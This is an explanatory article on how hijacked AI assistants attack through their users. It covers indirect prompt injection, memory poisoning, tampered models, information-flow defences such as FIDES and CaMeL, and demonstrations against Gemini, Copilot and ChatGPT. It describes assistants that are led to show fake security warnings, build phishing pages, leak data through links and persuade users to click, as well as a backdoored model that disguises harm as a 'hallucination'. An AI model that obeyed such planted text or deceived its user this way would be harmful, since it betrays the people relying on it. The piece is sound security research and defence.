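# How a hijacked AI assistant can attack through its own user

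## What is a compromised assistant, and how can it work through its user?

A compromised (or hijacked) AI assistant serves an attacker's goal while still appearing to serve its user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a long web page about travel insurance. The assistant summarises the policy accurately, then adds that the user must confirm their account today and gives a link for doing so. Nothing is wrong with the account. The page's owner had added a few lines, invisible to human readers, instructing any assistant that read them to end its summary with that warning.

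The assistant only wrote text here. It may be unable to send an email or run a program, perhaps because its developers withheld those abilities as a precaution, but the user can do both. An attack is user-mediated when the user takes the decisive step at the compromised assistant's prompting. Limiting what the assistant can do by itself does not rule out such an attack.

### How an assistant comes to serve an attacker

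A chatbot that answered only from its training would be fairly hard for an outsider to influence. But current assistants also search the web, read the page open in the browser, summarise email and use outside services, and each of these brings in text that other people wrote. The software around the model joins that text to the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the earlier conversation. The model receives all of it as one long sequence and answers by continuing that sequence.

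Nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat one part as an order and another as material to work on. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to trust some parts more than others. This training works most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one gets through. Having the model ignore every instruction it finds in a document wouldn't work either, because users reasonably ask assistants to follow an installation guide or deal with the requests in a colleague's email.

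OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as social engineering aimed at the AI, in which a third party misleads the model by getting instructions into the conversation. OpenAI compares this to phishing, in which deceptive messages trick people into giving away sensitive information, and calls defending against prompt injection a challenge for the whole industry.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker hides in material the assistant will later read. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They pointed out that an attacker can publish the text on a website and wait for a search to find it, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or put it in a snippet that the victim copies and pastes. In their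 tests, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, ended the conversation when a user typed instructions meant to break its rules, but accepted the same kind of instructions from a web page.

An attacker can also use the assistant's memory. Greshake and colleagues built a small chat application on GPT-4 and gave it a store of notes that lasted between conversations. An injected instruction got the application to save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, when it again followed the attacker's instruction to talk like a pirate. By then, the user might have long since closed the page containing the injected instruction and would see nothing suspicious.

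Attackers can also compromise the parts an assistant is built from. Many assistants load add-ons that connect them to, say, a calendar or a code repository, and the model reads whatever the add-on returns. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a connector whose output an attacker has shaped to suggest a next step, which the assistant mistakes for guidance about the task and carries out. Attackers can also alter the model itself. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists models among the components that can arrive already compromised. A compromised model is harder to detect than injected text because the attacker's changes are in the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and there may be no planted sentence for a filter to catch.

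Injecting text is the easiest way to compromise an assistant. The attacker needs little technical skill and no access to the assistant or its maker, only a place to put text where the assistant will read it.

### What the attacker wants from the user

The attacker's aim is often exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who is not entitled to it. Some exfiltration is automatic. For example, the chat window may load an image without the user doing anything, which sends out the data contained in the image's address. Where developers have blocked these methods, the attacker can try to get the user to click, disclose or run something.

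A web address can include extra text after the site's name, and opening the link sends that text to the site's server. A hijacked assistant that has read a private document can therefore leak part of it by writing it into a link that the user clicks. Greshake and colleagues noted that Bing Chat could display an innocent-looking phrase in place of the address, so the user would not see what the address contained. The linked page may also imitate a login screen or try to install malicious software.

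Disclosure gives the attacker information the assistant never had, such as a password or the real name of a pseudonymous writer. If the user types a secret into the chat, the attacker still needs a way to collect it. Greshake and colleagues described two methods. The assistant can put the secret in a web search that ends in a request to the attacker's site, or in a link for the user to follow. A false login page is simpler because it sends whatever the user types straight to the attacker.

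Running a command usually gives an attacker the most access. A command that the user pastes into their own computer runs with the user's permissions, so it may be able to read their files, copy saved logins and install other programs. Isolating the assistant does not prevent this, because the user is the one who runs the command. Greshake and colleagues suggested that a curious developer might run deliberately obscure code because a coding assistant had proposed it. They did not test whether anyone would, and their injections against the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were much less effective in larger programs.

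These acts often come in sequence. For example, a click leads to a false login page, where the user discloses a password. A user can also approve a payment or change a supplier's bank details in a company's records.

### The demonstrations of 2023

Most of this was already in Greshake and colleagues' paper, written within months of the first chatbots that could search the web. In its clearest example, the researchers imagined a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers, and wrote an injection that told Bing Chat to get the user's real name. One of them then played the user and asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day, and then about their work. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they published under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive online community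 and an access code it claimed to have made from the name. When the user asked what the link was, the chatbot praised the community at length and urged them to click.

The injection contained none of this patter. It told the model only to "persuade the user without raising suspicion". The same thing happened when the researchers tried outright fraud. They instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account to claim it. The instructions did not say how to be convincing, but the chatbot added that the offer would soon run out. When told only to get the user to follow a link, it presented the link as an urgent security update for the browser. Urgency and false authority are standard tools of fraud, and the model used both without being told to. An ordinary scammer has to write a script or type the messages live, but this attacker only had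 to state a goal, and the model adapted the persuasion to whatever the user had just revealed.

In another version, the researchers had the chatbot list the malicious link among its suggestions for further information, without pressuring the user. They thought this was arguably more dangerous because it looks exactly like a search chatbot's normal answer.

In these experiments, the researchers hid their instructions in pages on their own computers and played the victims themselves. The results therefore showed what a hijacked model of 2023 would write, but not how many people would go along with it.

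### Two names for the problem

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this question with 303 participants and called the phenomenon agent-mediated deception. An agent is an assistant that can plan and carry out tasks with tools. In their account, the attacker first corrupts something the agent relies on, such as the material it reads, its memory or its tools, and the agent then deceives the person who trusts it.

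The term "compromised assistant" covers more than assistants that attack through their users. In one example, an email agent steals data and then deletes the evidence, and the attacker only needs the user not to notice. Another example requires the user to act. A hidden note in a job applicant's résumé biases the agent's recommendation, and a manager hires the applicant because of it.

The other name, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", comes from OWASP, which published a list of the ten most important risks in agentic applications in December 2025. It is the ninth entry, ASI09. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies contributed to the list, and the review board included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Hidden instructions, malicious add-ons and poisoned memory have their own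 entries (ASI01, ASI04 and ASI06). ASI09 covers what can follow any of them, when an attacker exploits a person's excessive trust in the agent to get an unsafe or fraudulent action approved. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives the example of a finance worker whose assistant says a payment to a supplier is safe because it has checked the company's policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has distorted the check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

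*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that the risks it lists are not theoretical, and it names an incident or a published attack for six of its ten entries. ASI09 is one of the other four, so it offers weaker evidence that such attacks happen. The lack of examples may be because the harm looks like an employee's mistake. The log shows that a person approved a payment, but it may not show why.

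ASI09 also emphasizes approvals, so it is a slightly awkward fit for a chatbot with a link in its answer. The threat that OWASP calls "Human Manipulation" in its longer catalogue is a closer match. In one of its two scenarios, a compromised assistant tells its user to click on a supposed security update, which leads to a phishing site and the loss of the account. Greshake and colleagues had got Bing Chat to produce much the same message two years earlier.

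### How this differs from phishing, error and imitation

Ordinary phishing messages arrive uninvited, usually from strangers, and most people have had some warning about them. With a hijacked assistant, the user started the conversation and is waiting for the result. Li and colleagues describe this as a move from suspicion to delegation. Someone who has handed over a task is more like a manager asking "Is this done?" than a gatekeeper asking "Is this safe?", as they would be when reading an unexpected email.

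They probably make the distinction a little too sharp. Criminals have long sent requests from the hijacked email accounts of real colleagues, and in those attacks the messenger is also genuine and already trusted. But an assistant handles more of the exchange. It has often processed the relevant documents and the details of the user's task, so it can make its request when the user would expect one. It can also answer the user's doubts, as Bing Chat did when the researcher asked about the link.

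Assistants sometimes give a wrong address or a harmful command by mistake. To the user, this can look the same as an attack, and acting on it may cause harm, but no attacker is targeting the user or waiting to collect a password. A hijacked assistant can also persist, as Bing Chat could in the name-gathering test, where it was able to keep the injected goal throughout the conversation and ask again if the user had not answered the first time. OWASP has a separate entry for an agent that deceives people in pursuit of its task with no attacker involved.

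A fake assistant is an app or website that a criminal builds to imitate a known product. The user can check details such as the publisher's name or the site's address. A compromised assistant passes those checks because it is the real product and the user is properly logged in to it. Malicious add-ons and tampered models fall between the two, since a careful user might catch them at installation but would have little to check afterwards.

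So a user could notice an attack mainly through the content of the answer, and some attacks are easier to notice than others. The account warning in the insurance summary had nothing to do with the task, and a user might well wonder why it was there. Someone who asks for further reading and receives a list of links, one of them malicious, has no such cue. In their experiment, Li and colleagues built the attacks into realistic work tasks, and 8.6% of the participants noticed them.

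## Why do technical controls leave the path through the user open?

If few users notice a hijacked answer, it would be better to stop the attack in software than to rely on users to catch it. Developers have several ways to keep a hijacked assistant from sending data out by itself, and some work very well. But these controls restrict only the assistant, not the user's browser, phone or accounts.

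### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company uses source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering, to look for weak points in ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the assistant reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link, using a tool or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so hidden instructions do little harm if the assistant can't carry them out, and an email tool is fairly safe if no outsider can influence what it sends.

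Malicious text is hard to keep away from an assistant. According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as difficult as recognising a lie. In an attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, an email read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It said the assistant was fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

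Training the model to refuse helps, but attackers can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

So OpenAI also tries to limit the damage at the sinks. It says dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards", and one of those safeguards is asking the user. In a user-mediated attack, however, the user is the sink, because a person reading the answer can follow a link, use a tool and send information to a third party, the same three capabilities OpenAI lists for the assistant.

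### What each control closes

Developers first dealt with images that load automatically and leak private text through their addresses. In the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher recalls reporting this flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a header that stops the browser from loading such images. But the model can still put the same address in an ordinary link for the user to click. OpenAI acknowledges this risk on a help page.

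A list of permitted addresses keeps the assistant from contacting servers its developer doesn't know. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. Strict lists also produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through them. And the list only governs requests the assistant makes, so the user can still copy an unlisted address from the answer and open it in their own browser.

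OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to conversations records public addresses. If the address the assistant is about to load is among them, it is unlikely to contain anything from the user's conversation, and the assistant may load it. Otherwise, the assistant looks elsewhere or the user gets a warning. This closes the leak through the address itself, but a false login page can have an ordinary public address with no private data in it, and the theft begins only when the user types something in. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a site "won't try to socially engineer you".

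The strictest control is to cut the assistant off from the network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that does most of this. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Web browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode, deep research, file downloads and most images. Users can no longer approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor, an unusual restriction because it takes a choice away from the user as well as the assistant.

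The user can still copy that code and run it elsewhere. Similarly, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) doesn't contain a command that the user pastes into their own terminal. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can affect what ChatGPT writes. On personal accounts, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from a label beside the message box. A hijacked assistant could in principle also ask the user to do this, perhaps by blaming the mode for a missing chart.

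### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control is more systematic than blocking exits one at a time, where the developer may miss some. The system labels every piece of data, carries the labels along as data is combined, and checks them before any data leaves or any action takes effect.

A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data, and a trust label (researchers call it an integrity label) records whether an attacker could have influenced it. According to *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, sensitive data should not reach a destination that isn't authorised to receive it, and untrusted data should not influence an action that requires trusted input.

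Microsoft's FIDES shows how this works in an AI agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the secrecy label as a set of authorised readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. For trust, a single untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. If the system makes a text z from x and y, then:

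- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

A language model complicates this because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input shaped a given answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now a system has to assume they all did, so the answer gets the combined labels of everything the model read.

FIDES then applies two rules before a tool runs. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A tool may send data out only if every recipient is authorised to read it. Developers can require both rules or let some tools run if they meet either one. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to a stranger. The model's context is untrusted as soon as it contains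 that email, and the stranger is not authorised to read the message, so FIDES blocks the call even if the model has been completely fooled.

Applied naively, this would stop most useful work after the first untrusted email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables. The planning model can pass these variables to tools without seeing their contents, and a second model, which has no tools, can answer questions about them. If the planning model only needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, the system can force the second model to answer yes or no, which limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

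CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, uses similar ideas. It tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before a tool runs. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. An undefended system completed 84%. No injection succeeded against CaMeL within the threat model its designers set. Costa and colleagues also counted no successful injections on AgentDojo once FIDES enforced its policies.

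These results are much stronger than those from filters or training, and they hold even if an attacker persuades the model. However, they depend on what the designers count as an attack.

### Why the displayed answer passes

The two rules have little effect on an answer shown on the user's own screen. The secrecy rule is satisfied because the user is the only recipient and is normally authorised to read their own email and files. The trust rule covers consequential actions, and Costa and colleagues treat responses to the user as inconsequential. FIDES checks its policies just before tool calls, and showing an answer isn't a tool call. Costa and colleagues add that a developer can move the check earlier where responses to the user shouldn't be assumed inconsequential.

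Their own experiments show how much depends on the assumption. They tightened the secrecy rule so that an email or chat message containing an untrusted link would violate it, because a link can carry data out. The stricter rule covered tools that write or send, but not the assistant's reply to its user, who can also click a link.

Costa and colleagues write in an appendix that they "do not protect against" attacks that change only the assistant's text, because these neither change the planner's course nor violate confidentiality. One such attack, from AgentDojo, tries to make the assistant say that the user should visit a particular place because it is gorgeous. Costa and colleagues also leave text-only attacks out when counting real injections. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 14 successes against one of their simpler designs with policies on, all in travel tasks. After inspecting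 the cases, they reduced the number to zero because some were text-only attacks, some were scoring errors, and some were actions that the policy deliberately allowed.

CaMeL has a similar limit. According to Narisetty and colleagues, checking actions does not stop an injected instruction addressed to the user, and stopping such instructions is explicitly not one of CaMeL's goals.

Technical controls let untrusted text reach the user because some tasks require it. A summary of a stranger's email is itself untrusted, so an assistant that could not display untrusted text could not summarise the email. In one of Costa and colleagues' worked examples, the user asks about a hotel in Paris and wants a room booked if its rating is above 4. FIDES books the room but leaves the summary of the reviews hidden in a variable. To show it to the user, the developer has to accept untrusted text in the answer.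 Policy checks also already prevent agents from completing many tasks. With GPT-4o, a basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Extending the checks to everything the user reads would reduce what the assistant can do even further.

Costa and colleagues point out, though, that the text is still labeled as untrusted, so the system could mark it on the screen or block it.

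### A login code, step by step

An accountant uses an assistant that runs in a sandbox with no network access. It can read uploaded files and write answers. The accountant gives it the firm's payment records and a supplier's report, and asks whether the totals agree. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the report.

The assistant compares the totals correctly. It then says that two invoices are missing and that the accountant can find them by signing in to the supplier's document portal with their work account. It gives the address and mentions that the accountant will need the code sent to their phone.

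The attacker runs the portal. When the accountant enters a username and password, the attacker's server passes them to the real login service, which sends a one-time code to the accountant's phone. The accountant types the code into the fake portal within a minute or so, and the attacker uses it to log in.

| Item | Who may read it | Trusted? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's request | Anyone | Yes | Starts the task |
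| The firm's payment records | The accountant | Yes | Lets the assistant read them |
| The supplier's report | Anyone | No | Lets the assistant read it |
| The assistant's answer | The accountant | No | Displays it, because the reader is authorised and no tool runs |
| The password and code | No label | No label | Nothing, because they never enter the system |

All the labels are correct. The answer is labeled secret because it draws on the payment records and untrusted because it draws on the report, and the system shows it to the one person who is allowed to read it. No data leaves the sandbox. The password is in the accountant's memory. The code is on their phone, and it didn't exist yet when the assistant wrote its answer.

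The accountant also has what the assistant lacks to finish the attack: a browser with a network connection, a phone that receives codes and an account that the firm's systems accept. A different injection might instead get the accountant to phone someone posing as technical support and read out the code.

If the accountant typed the code into the chat, this assistant could not pass it on. In a connected system, the labels might even make things worse, because FIDES by default treats what the user types as trusted and public. Unless the developer chose a stricter label, the secrecy rule would let the assistant send a pasted code anywhere.

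In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) describes an assistant that does hold the secret. It replies to meeting requests using the user's calendar and has a private reset code in memory, and an injected instruction makes it include the code in a reply. Dongol counts this as a leak because a reference agent that does the same task but never obeys injected text would never send the code. Dongol proves that revoking the relevant tools before the agent reads anything untrusted can stop some leaks of this kind. That defense doesn't apply to the accountant's assistant, which has no sending tool to revoke and no code to send.

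### Secure alone, insecure with its user

In computer science, a system satisfies non-interference if what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets inside it. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the observer can't tell them apart, so the system leaks nothing to that observer.

The accountant's assistant trivially satisfies this condition with respect to the network, because it sends nothing in any run. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call also automatically counts as secure under the comparison with a reference agent, even though it may leave the agent useless.

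Now count the accountant as part of the system. Let *a* be the text the attacker planted, *s* the firm's records, *d*(*a*, *s*) the answer on the screen and *c* the login code. What the attacker sees is whatever the accountant sends to the false portal after reading the answer:

*o* = *U*(*d*(*a*, *s*), *c*)

*U* stands for how the accountant responds. If the report contains no injection, *o* is empty whatever the code is. If it contains one and the accountant complies, *o* includes *c*. Two runs with the codes 381204 and 905517 then look different to the attacker, so the combined system fails non-interference although the assistant by itself satisfies it. The proof about the assistant is still valid, but it covers only what happens up to the point where the output appears on the screen. The accountant acts after that, and the act depends on the attacker's text.

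Dongol states that the theorems assume that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see, such as loading an image. A click on a link to the attacker's site is also visible to the attacker, but the user causes it.

However, non-interference is too strict for most useful software. An agent that tells people when its user is free violates it by design. Costa and colleagues use a weaker property, which stops secrets from being copied to outsiders but doesn't limit what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of tools. People also often give out secrets deliberately, such as when they log in, so it is more useful to ask whether the attacker caused the release.

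Zdancewic and Myers made this idea precise in 2001 as robust declassification. Declassification means deliberately releasing something secret. It is robust if an attacker can affect neither whether the release happens nor what it contains, which means that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who merely watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a very small program:

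if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

Here *z* is secret and *y* is public, and the program copies *z* into *y* only when *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the secret is released, and one who can change *z*, perhaps by having another secret copied into it, controls what is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can change neither.

In the accountant's case, *x* is whether the accountant believes the request and *z* is what they type into the portal. An attacker who only watched would have learned nothing, but the injected text affects *x* by giving the accountant a plausible reason to sign in. It can also affect *z* by asking for an account recovery code instead.

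FIDES uses a form of robust declassification for some tools. It can allow a tool call that would break the secrecy rule if the call comes from a trusted context, because it assumes the release is intentional. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which extends FIDES, explicitly assumes that the user is trusted. That is sensible as long as the user's wishes are their own. But if a hijacked answer persuades the user to ask for something, the request comes back as a trusted message, and the system has no record that an attacker suggested it. Narisetty and colleagues cite a simpler version, in which someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text, so the text is mislabelled from the start.

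Kolluri and colleagues also let the user endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. In their example, a harmless email lists ten tasks, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. If the email were harmful, one mistaken endorsement would make all ten actions trusted.

### Is this ordinary user error?

One could object that the accountant simply typed a code into the wrong website, a mistake people made long before AI assistants existed. People don't call a PDF reader insecure when a PDF contains false information.

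FIDES and CaMeL both state where their protection ends, and leaving the path through the user outside it is mostly defensible. A proof about software can't cover what a person does after reading its output unless it includes a model of how people behave. Users are also entitled to give out their own secrets, and a system that prevented this would stop them from logging in to anything.

The comparison with a PDF reader is weaker. A PDF reader shows the supplier's text as the supplier's document, while the assistant presents advice from that text as its own recommendation, next to a correct comparison of the totals. The accountant can no longer see that the advice to sign in came from the supplier's document. In a system like FIDES, the software labels the answer as untrusted, so a developer who displays it without a mark is withholding information the user could have used.

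Robust declassification also gives a way to tell a mistake from an attack, by asking whether the same accountant, with the same habits, would have done the same thing without the attacker's text. Someone who mistypes the address of a login page would have done so anyway. In the example, the code would have stayed on the phone without the attacker's text, so the accountant's carelessness may have been necessary for the theft but did not start it.

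OpenAI makes a related argument for limiting AI agents, which, like customer service employees, will sometimes be fooled. An employee who can issue refunds will sooner or later believe a dishonest customer, so the company caps the refunds and has its systems flag likely phishing emails. The argument applies at least as well to the person reading the AI agent's answer, who may have more authority than the employee or the agent and, in the accountant's case, has no such cap.

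## Which attacks have been demonstrated, and which have criminals used?

The accountant is fictional, but researchers have made Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT show their users false warnings, malicious links and imitation checkout pages. Criminals have tried several related methods, but there is much less evidence about the results. Investigators have described one victim in detail, a Mac user who followed instructions in a stranger's conversation with ChatGPT and whose own assistant played no part.

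### False warnings in summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an early demonstration in Gmail, which a researcher had reported to 0din, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI. The researcher put an invisible instruction in an email. When the recipient asked Gemini, Google's assistant, for a summary, Gemini ended it with a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised, along with a phone number to call. The email had no link or attachment for a filter to inspect, and the rest of the fraud would have happened over the phone.

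According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and to block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped this version, which used a phone number. TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) adds that Google had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. Researchers first reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Figueroa found that the technique still worked after Google published countermeasures.

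The security company Permiso produced similar warnings in Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways to ask Copilot for an email summary: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams. Copilot refused to summarise a short email with an obvious planted instruction. With longer, more ordinary emails, Outlook's button was unpredictable, and the chat pane usually ignored the instruction but followed it in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary and then add the attacker's text. In the finished demonstration, that text was a security alert about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link for securing the account.

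Permiso gives no success rates, so it's hard to say how reliable these attacks were. The differences between the three places still matter, because a user who has seen Copilot reject a suspicious email in Outlook has no reason to expect weaker protection in Teams.

The researchers' email also instructed Copilot to look up the user's recent Teams messages with a colleague, and Copilot said it would. In some tests, it put recent workplace content into the attacker's link, the kind of leak that Greshake and colleagues had described. The false alert gave the user a reason to click the link. Permiso cautions that theft is not guaranteed, because it depends on what Copilot can access and how the organisation's other security tools treat the link.

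Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of the report and finished releasing fixes on March 11, 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's record of the flaw, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. The record lists the flaw as requiring user interaction and as not exploited. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, Underhill (2026) quotes Andi Ahmeti, the researcher who found the flaw, as most struck by "how much more convincing the output became" inside Copilot's own window. This was Ahmeti's impression, and Permiso did not measure whether recipients shared it.

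In May 2026, Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, a version for web pages. The user opens a page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it through a browser menu. The researchers tried this with a project description on the code-sharing site GitHub and with an ordinary web page of their own. ChatGPT summarised each accurately, then added the attacker's text, such as a notice about a new device on the user's account. The text included a working link, and nothing showed that the link came from the page.

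In one variant, ChatGPT displayed a QR code instead. Scanning it opens the attacker's site on the user's phone. The address never appears on the computer, so the computer's link preview, list of dangerous sites and password manager check of the site name do not apply. ChatGPT also automatically loaded images from the attacker's server. This did not send out the conversation, but it revealed the user's IP address, browser type and the time of ChatGPT's answer. An attacker could use this to confirm that a particular target had read the page and then follow up.

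OpenAI's response was less clear than Microsoft's. On April 30, OpenAI told Permiso that it could not reproduce the problem from the details in the first report. It classified a fuller report as not applicable, then as a duplicate. The duplicate label means that someone had already reported the issue, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI intended to fix it. On May 31, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded from this timeline that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed it since.

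### Commands and tailor-made forms

A false warning works only if the user follows it to another site or makes a phone call. In 2025, the security company CloudSEK tested whether a summary could instead contain the harmful step itself. CloudSEK borrowed the idea from ClickFix, a scam that shows victims a fake problem and gets them to paste and run a command to fix it.

CloudSEK built a web page that appeared to discuss nerve signals and the immune system, and hid instructions for the assistant in it. When the researchers summarised the page with Sider.ai, a commercial tool, the summary included instructions to paste a command into the Windows Run box, a small window for starting programs. The command was harmless. In most runs the summary contained only the steps for running it. In others it gave steps to resolve "the issue" and then described research into neuromuscular signalling, which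 might have made some readers suspicious.

The test worked equally well on a summarising tool that CloudSEK had built, and the company concluded that any summariser that reads a page's raw text is vulnerable. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two tools, only one of them commercial. CloudSEK acknowledges that other models may behave differently and that software can detect the hidden text before the model reads it. No outside user saw the summaries, so the test does not show whether anyone would have run the command.

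In 2026, Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* described attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT that exploited whatever the user had asked for. The researchers planted instructions in a shared document or email that the assistant would read. In one demonstration, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replied that the answer was ready and gave a link that downloaded a web page it had just written. The page looked like an Amazon checkout and asked for an email address, a password, a delivery address and card details. It sent whatever the user entered to the researchers' server.

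The attacker chose in advance which details to ask for but let the assistant design a page to suit the user's request, so someone with a banking question could have received a banking page instead. In Greshake and colleagues' tests, Bing Chat wrote only the persuasive messages. Here the assistant also made the false website, which a criminal would otherwise have to build and host before knowing who would visit.

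Radware's second demonstration took information the assistant already had. When the user asked for help understanding a finance report, the assistant collected personal details from its memory and connected services and put them into a downloadable file. The details included the user's home address, phone number and workplace, and the times the user usually visited a café and came home. When the user opened the file, it sent the details to the researchers' server. Radware calls this "one-click" exfiltration, though the user has to click the link and then open the file.

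Microsoft passed the report to its product team. OpenAI's bug-bounty programme classified it as not applicable because, in OpenAI's view, Radware had not shown how the attack differed from other ways of persuading a victim to open a malicious file. Radware replied that in this case the victim had asked a question and was waiting for the assistant's answer.

OpenAI was right that the harm starts when the user opens a file. But ChatGPT wrote that file and offered it to the user, so OpenAI had chances to stop the attack that it wouldn't have had if a stranger had emailed the file. Radware could no longer reproduce the attack on either assistant in later tests, which suggests that both companies had blocked these particular routes.

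### A tampered model that makes suggestions

Many assistants end an answer by offering to do more. Wang, Feng and colleagues designed an attack around this habit in *The Invitation Trap* (2026). The tampered model answers the first question properly, then suggests a next step that contains a particular word. For example, it might offer to improve the user's program with pandas, a common tool for handling data. If the user accepts and repeats the word, the next answer contains something harmful, such as code that deletes files. If the user declines, the model keeps trying to persuade them. If the user discovers the harm and complains, the model apologises for a "hallucination" and promises it won't happen again.

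An attacker could build this behaviour into the model during training. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues used a cheaper method, which was to put eight worked examples of the behaviour into the text that the model reads before the conversation. They measured success in two stages:

effective success rate = P(user accepts) × P(model delivers the harm | user accepts)

On programming tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the two rates were 78.9% and 92.7%, which multiply to 73.1%. In the first stage, language models played the users, with personalities that the researchers had written. The "novice", written to be agreeable and curious, accepted every time. The "expert" accepted more often than the "generalist", 79.1% against 57.6%, probably because the researchers had made the generalist less curious. The second stage counted harmful answers from the model, so the 73.1% does not measure how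 often a person would run the code.

The comparisons within the simulation are more informative. The first rate fell from 78.9% to 22.0% when the model made no suggestion and just waited for a word that the user seemed likely to type. It fell to 15.0% when the model made the same suggestion regardless of the task. So the attack depended on the model making a suggestion and fitting it to the conversation.

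Wang and colleagues also looked at 2,958 real conversations in which ChatGPT had made a specific suggestion, and found that nearly half of the users accepted it. These were ordinary suggestions from a model that nobody had tampered with. The result shows that an attacker would have plenty of opportunities, but people might be more careful with a suggestion to run code on their own computer.

The models differed in how well they resisted the attack. GPT-5.1 resisted the planted examples and, in a few cases, followed their reasoning up to the harmful step, then replaced that step with an innocent one. Qwen-3.5-Plus recognised the plan to delete files and refused in nearly half the cases. But when the researchers replaced the deletion with code that would run forever, the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time, and when they used false information, it succeeded 98.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues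 also tested a defence that rewrote any acceptance from the user as "Go ahead with your suggestion", which removed the trigger word. This stopped every attack in their tests, though an attacker who knew about it could presumably choose a different signal.

### What ClickFix shows about pasted commands

Researchers ran all the attacks above, mostly against themselves. Criminals use ClickFix very often, usually without an AI assistant. According to Microsoft, the victim reaches a malicious page through an email, an advertisement or a hacked legitimate website. The page shows a small problem, such as a document that won't open or a check that the visitor is human. When the victim clicks the button to continue, the page copies a command to the clipboard and displays instructions for opening the Run box, pasting the command and pressing Enter. The command downloads malware, most often a program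 that steals saved passwords and other data.

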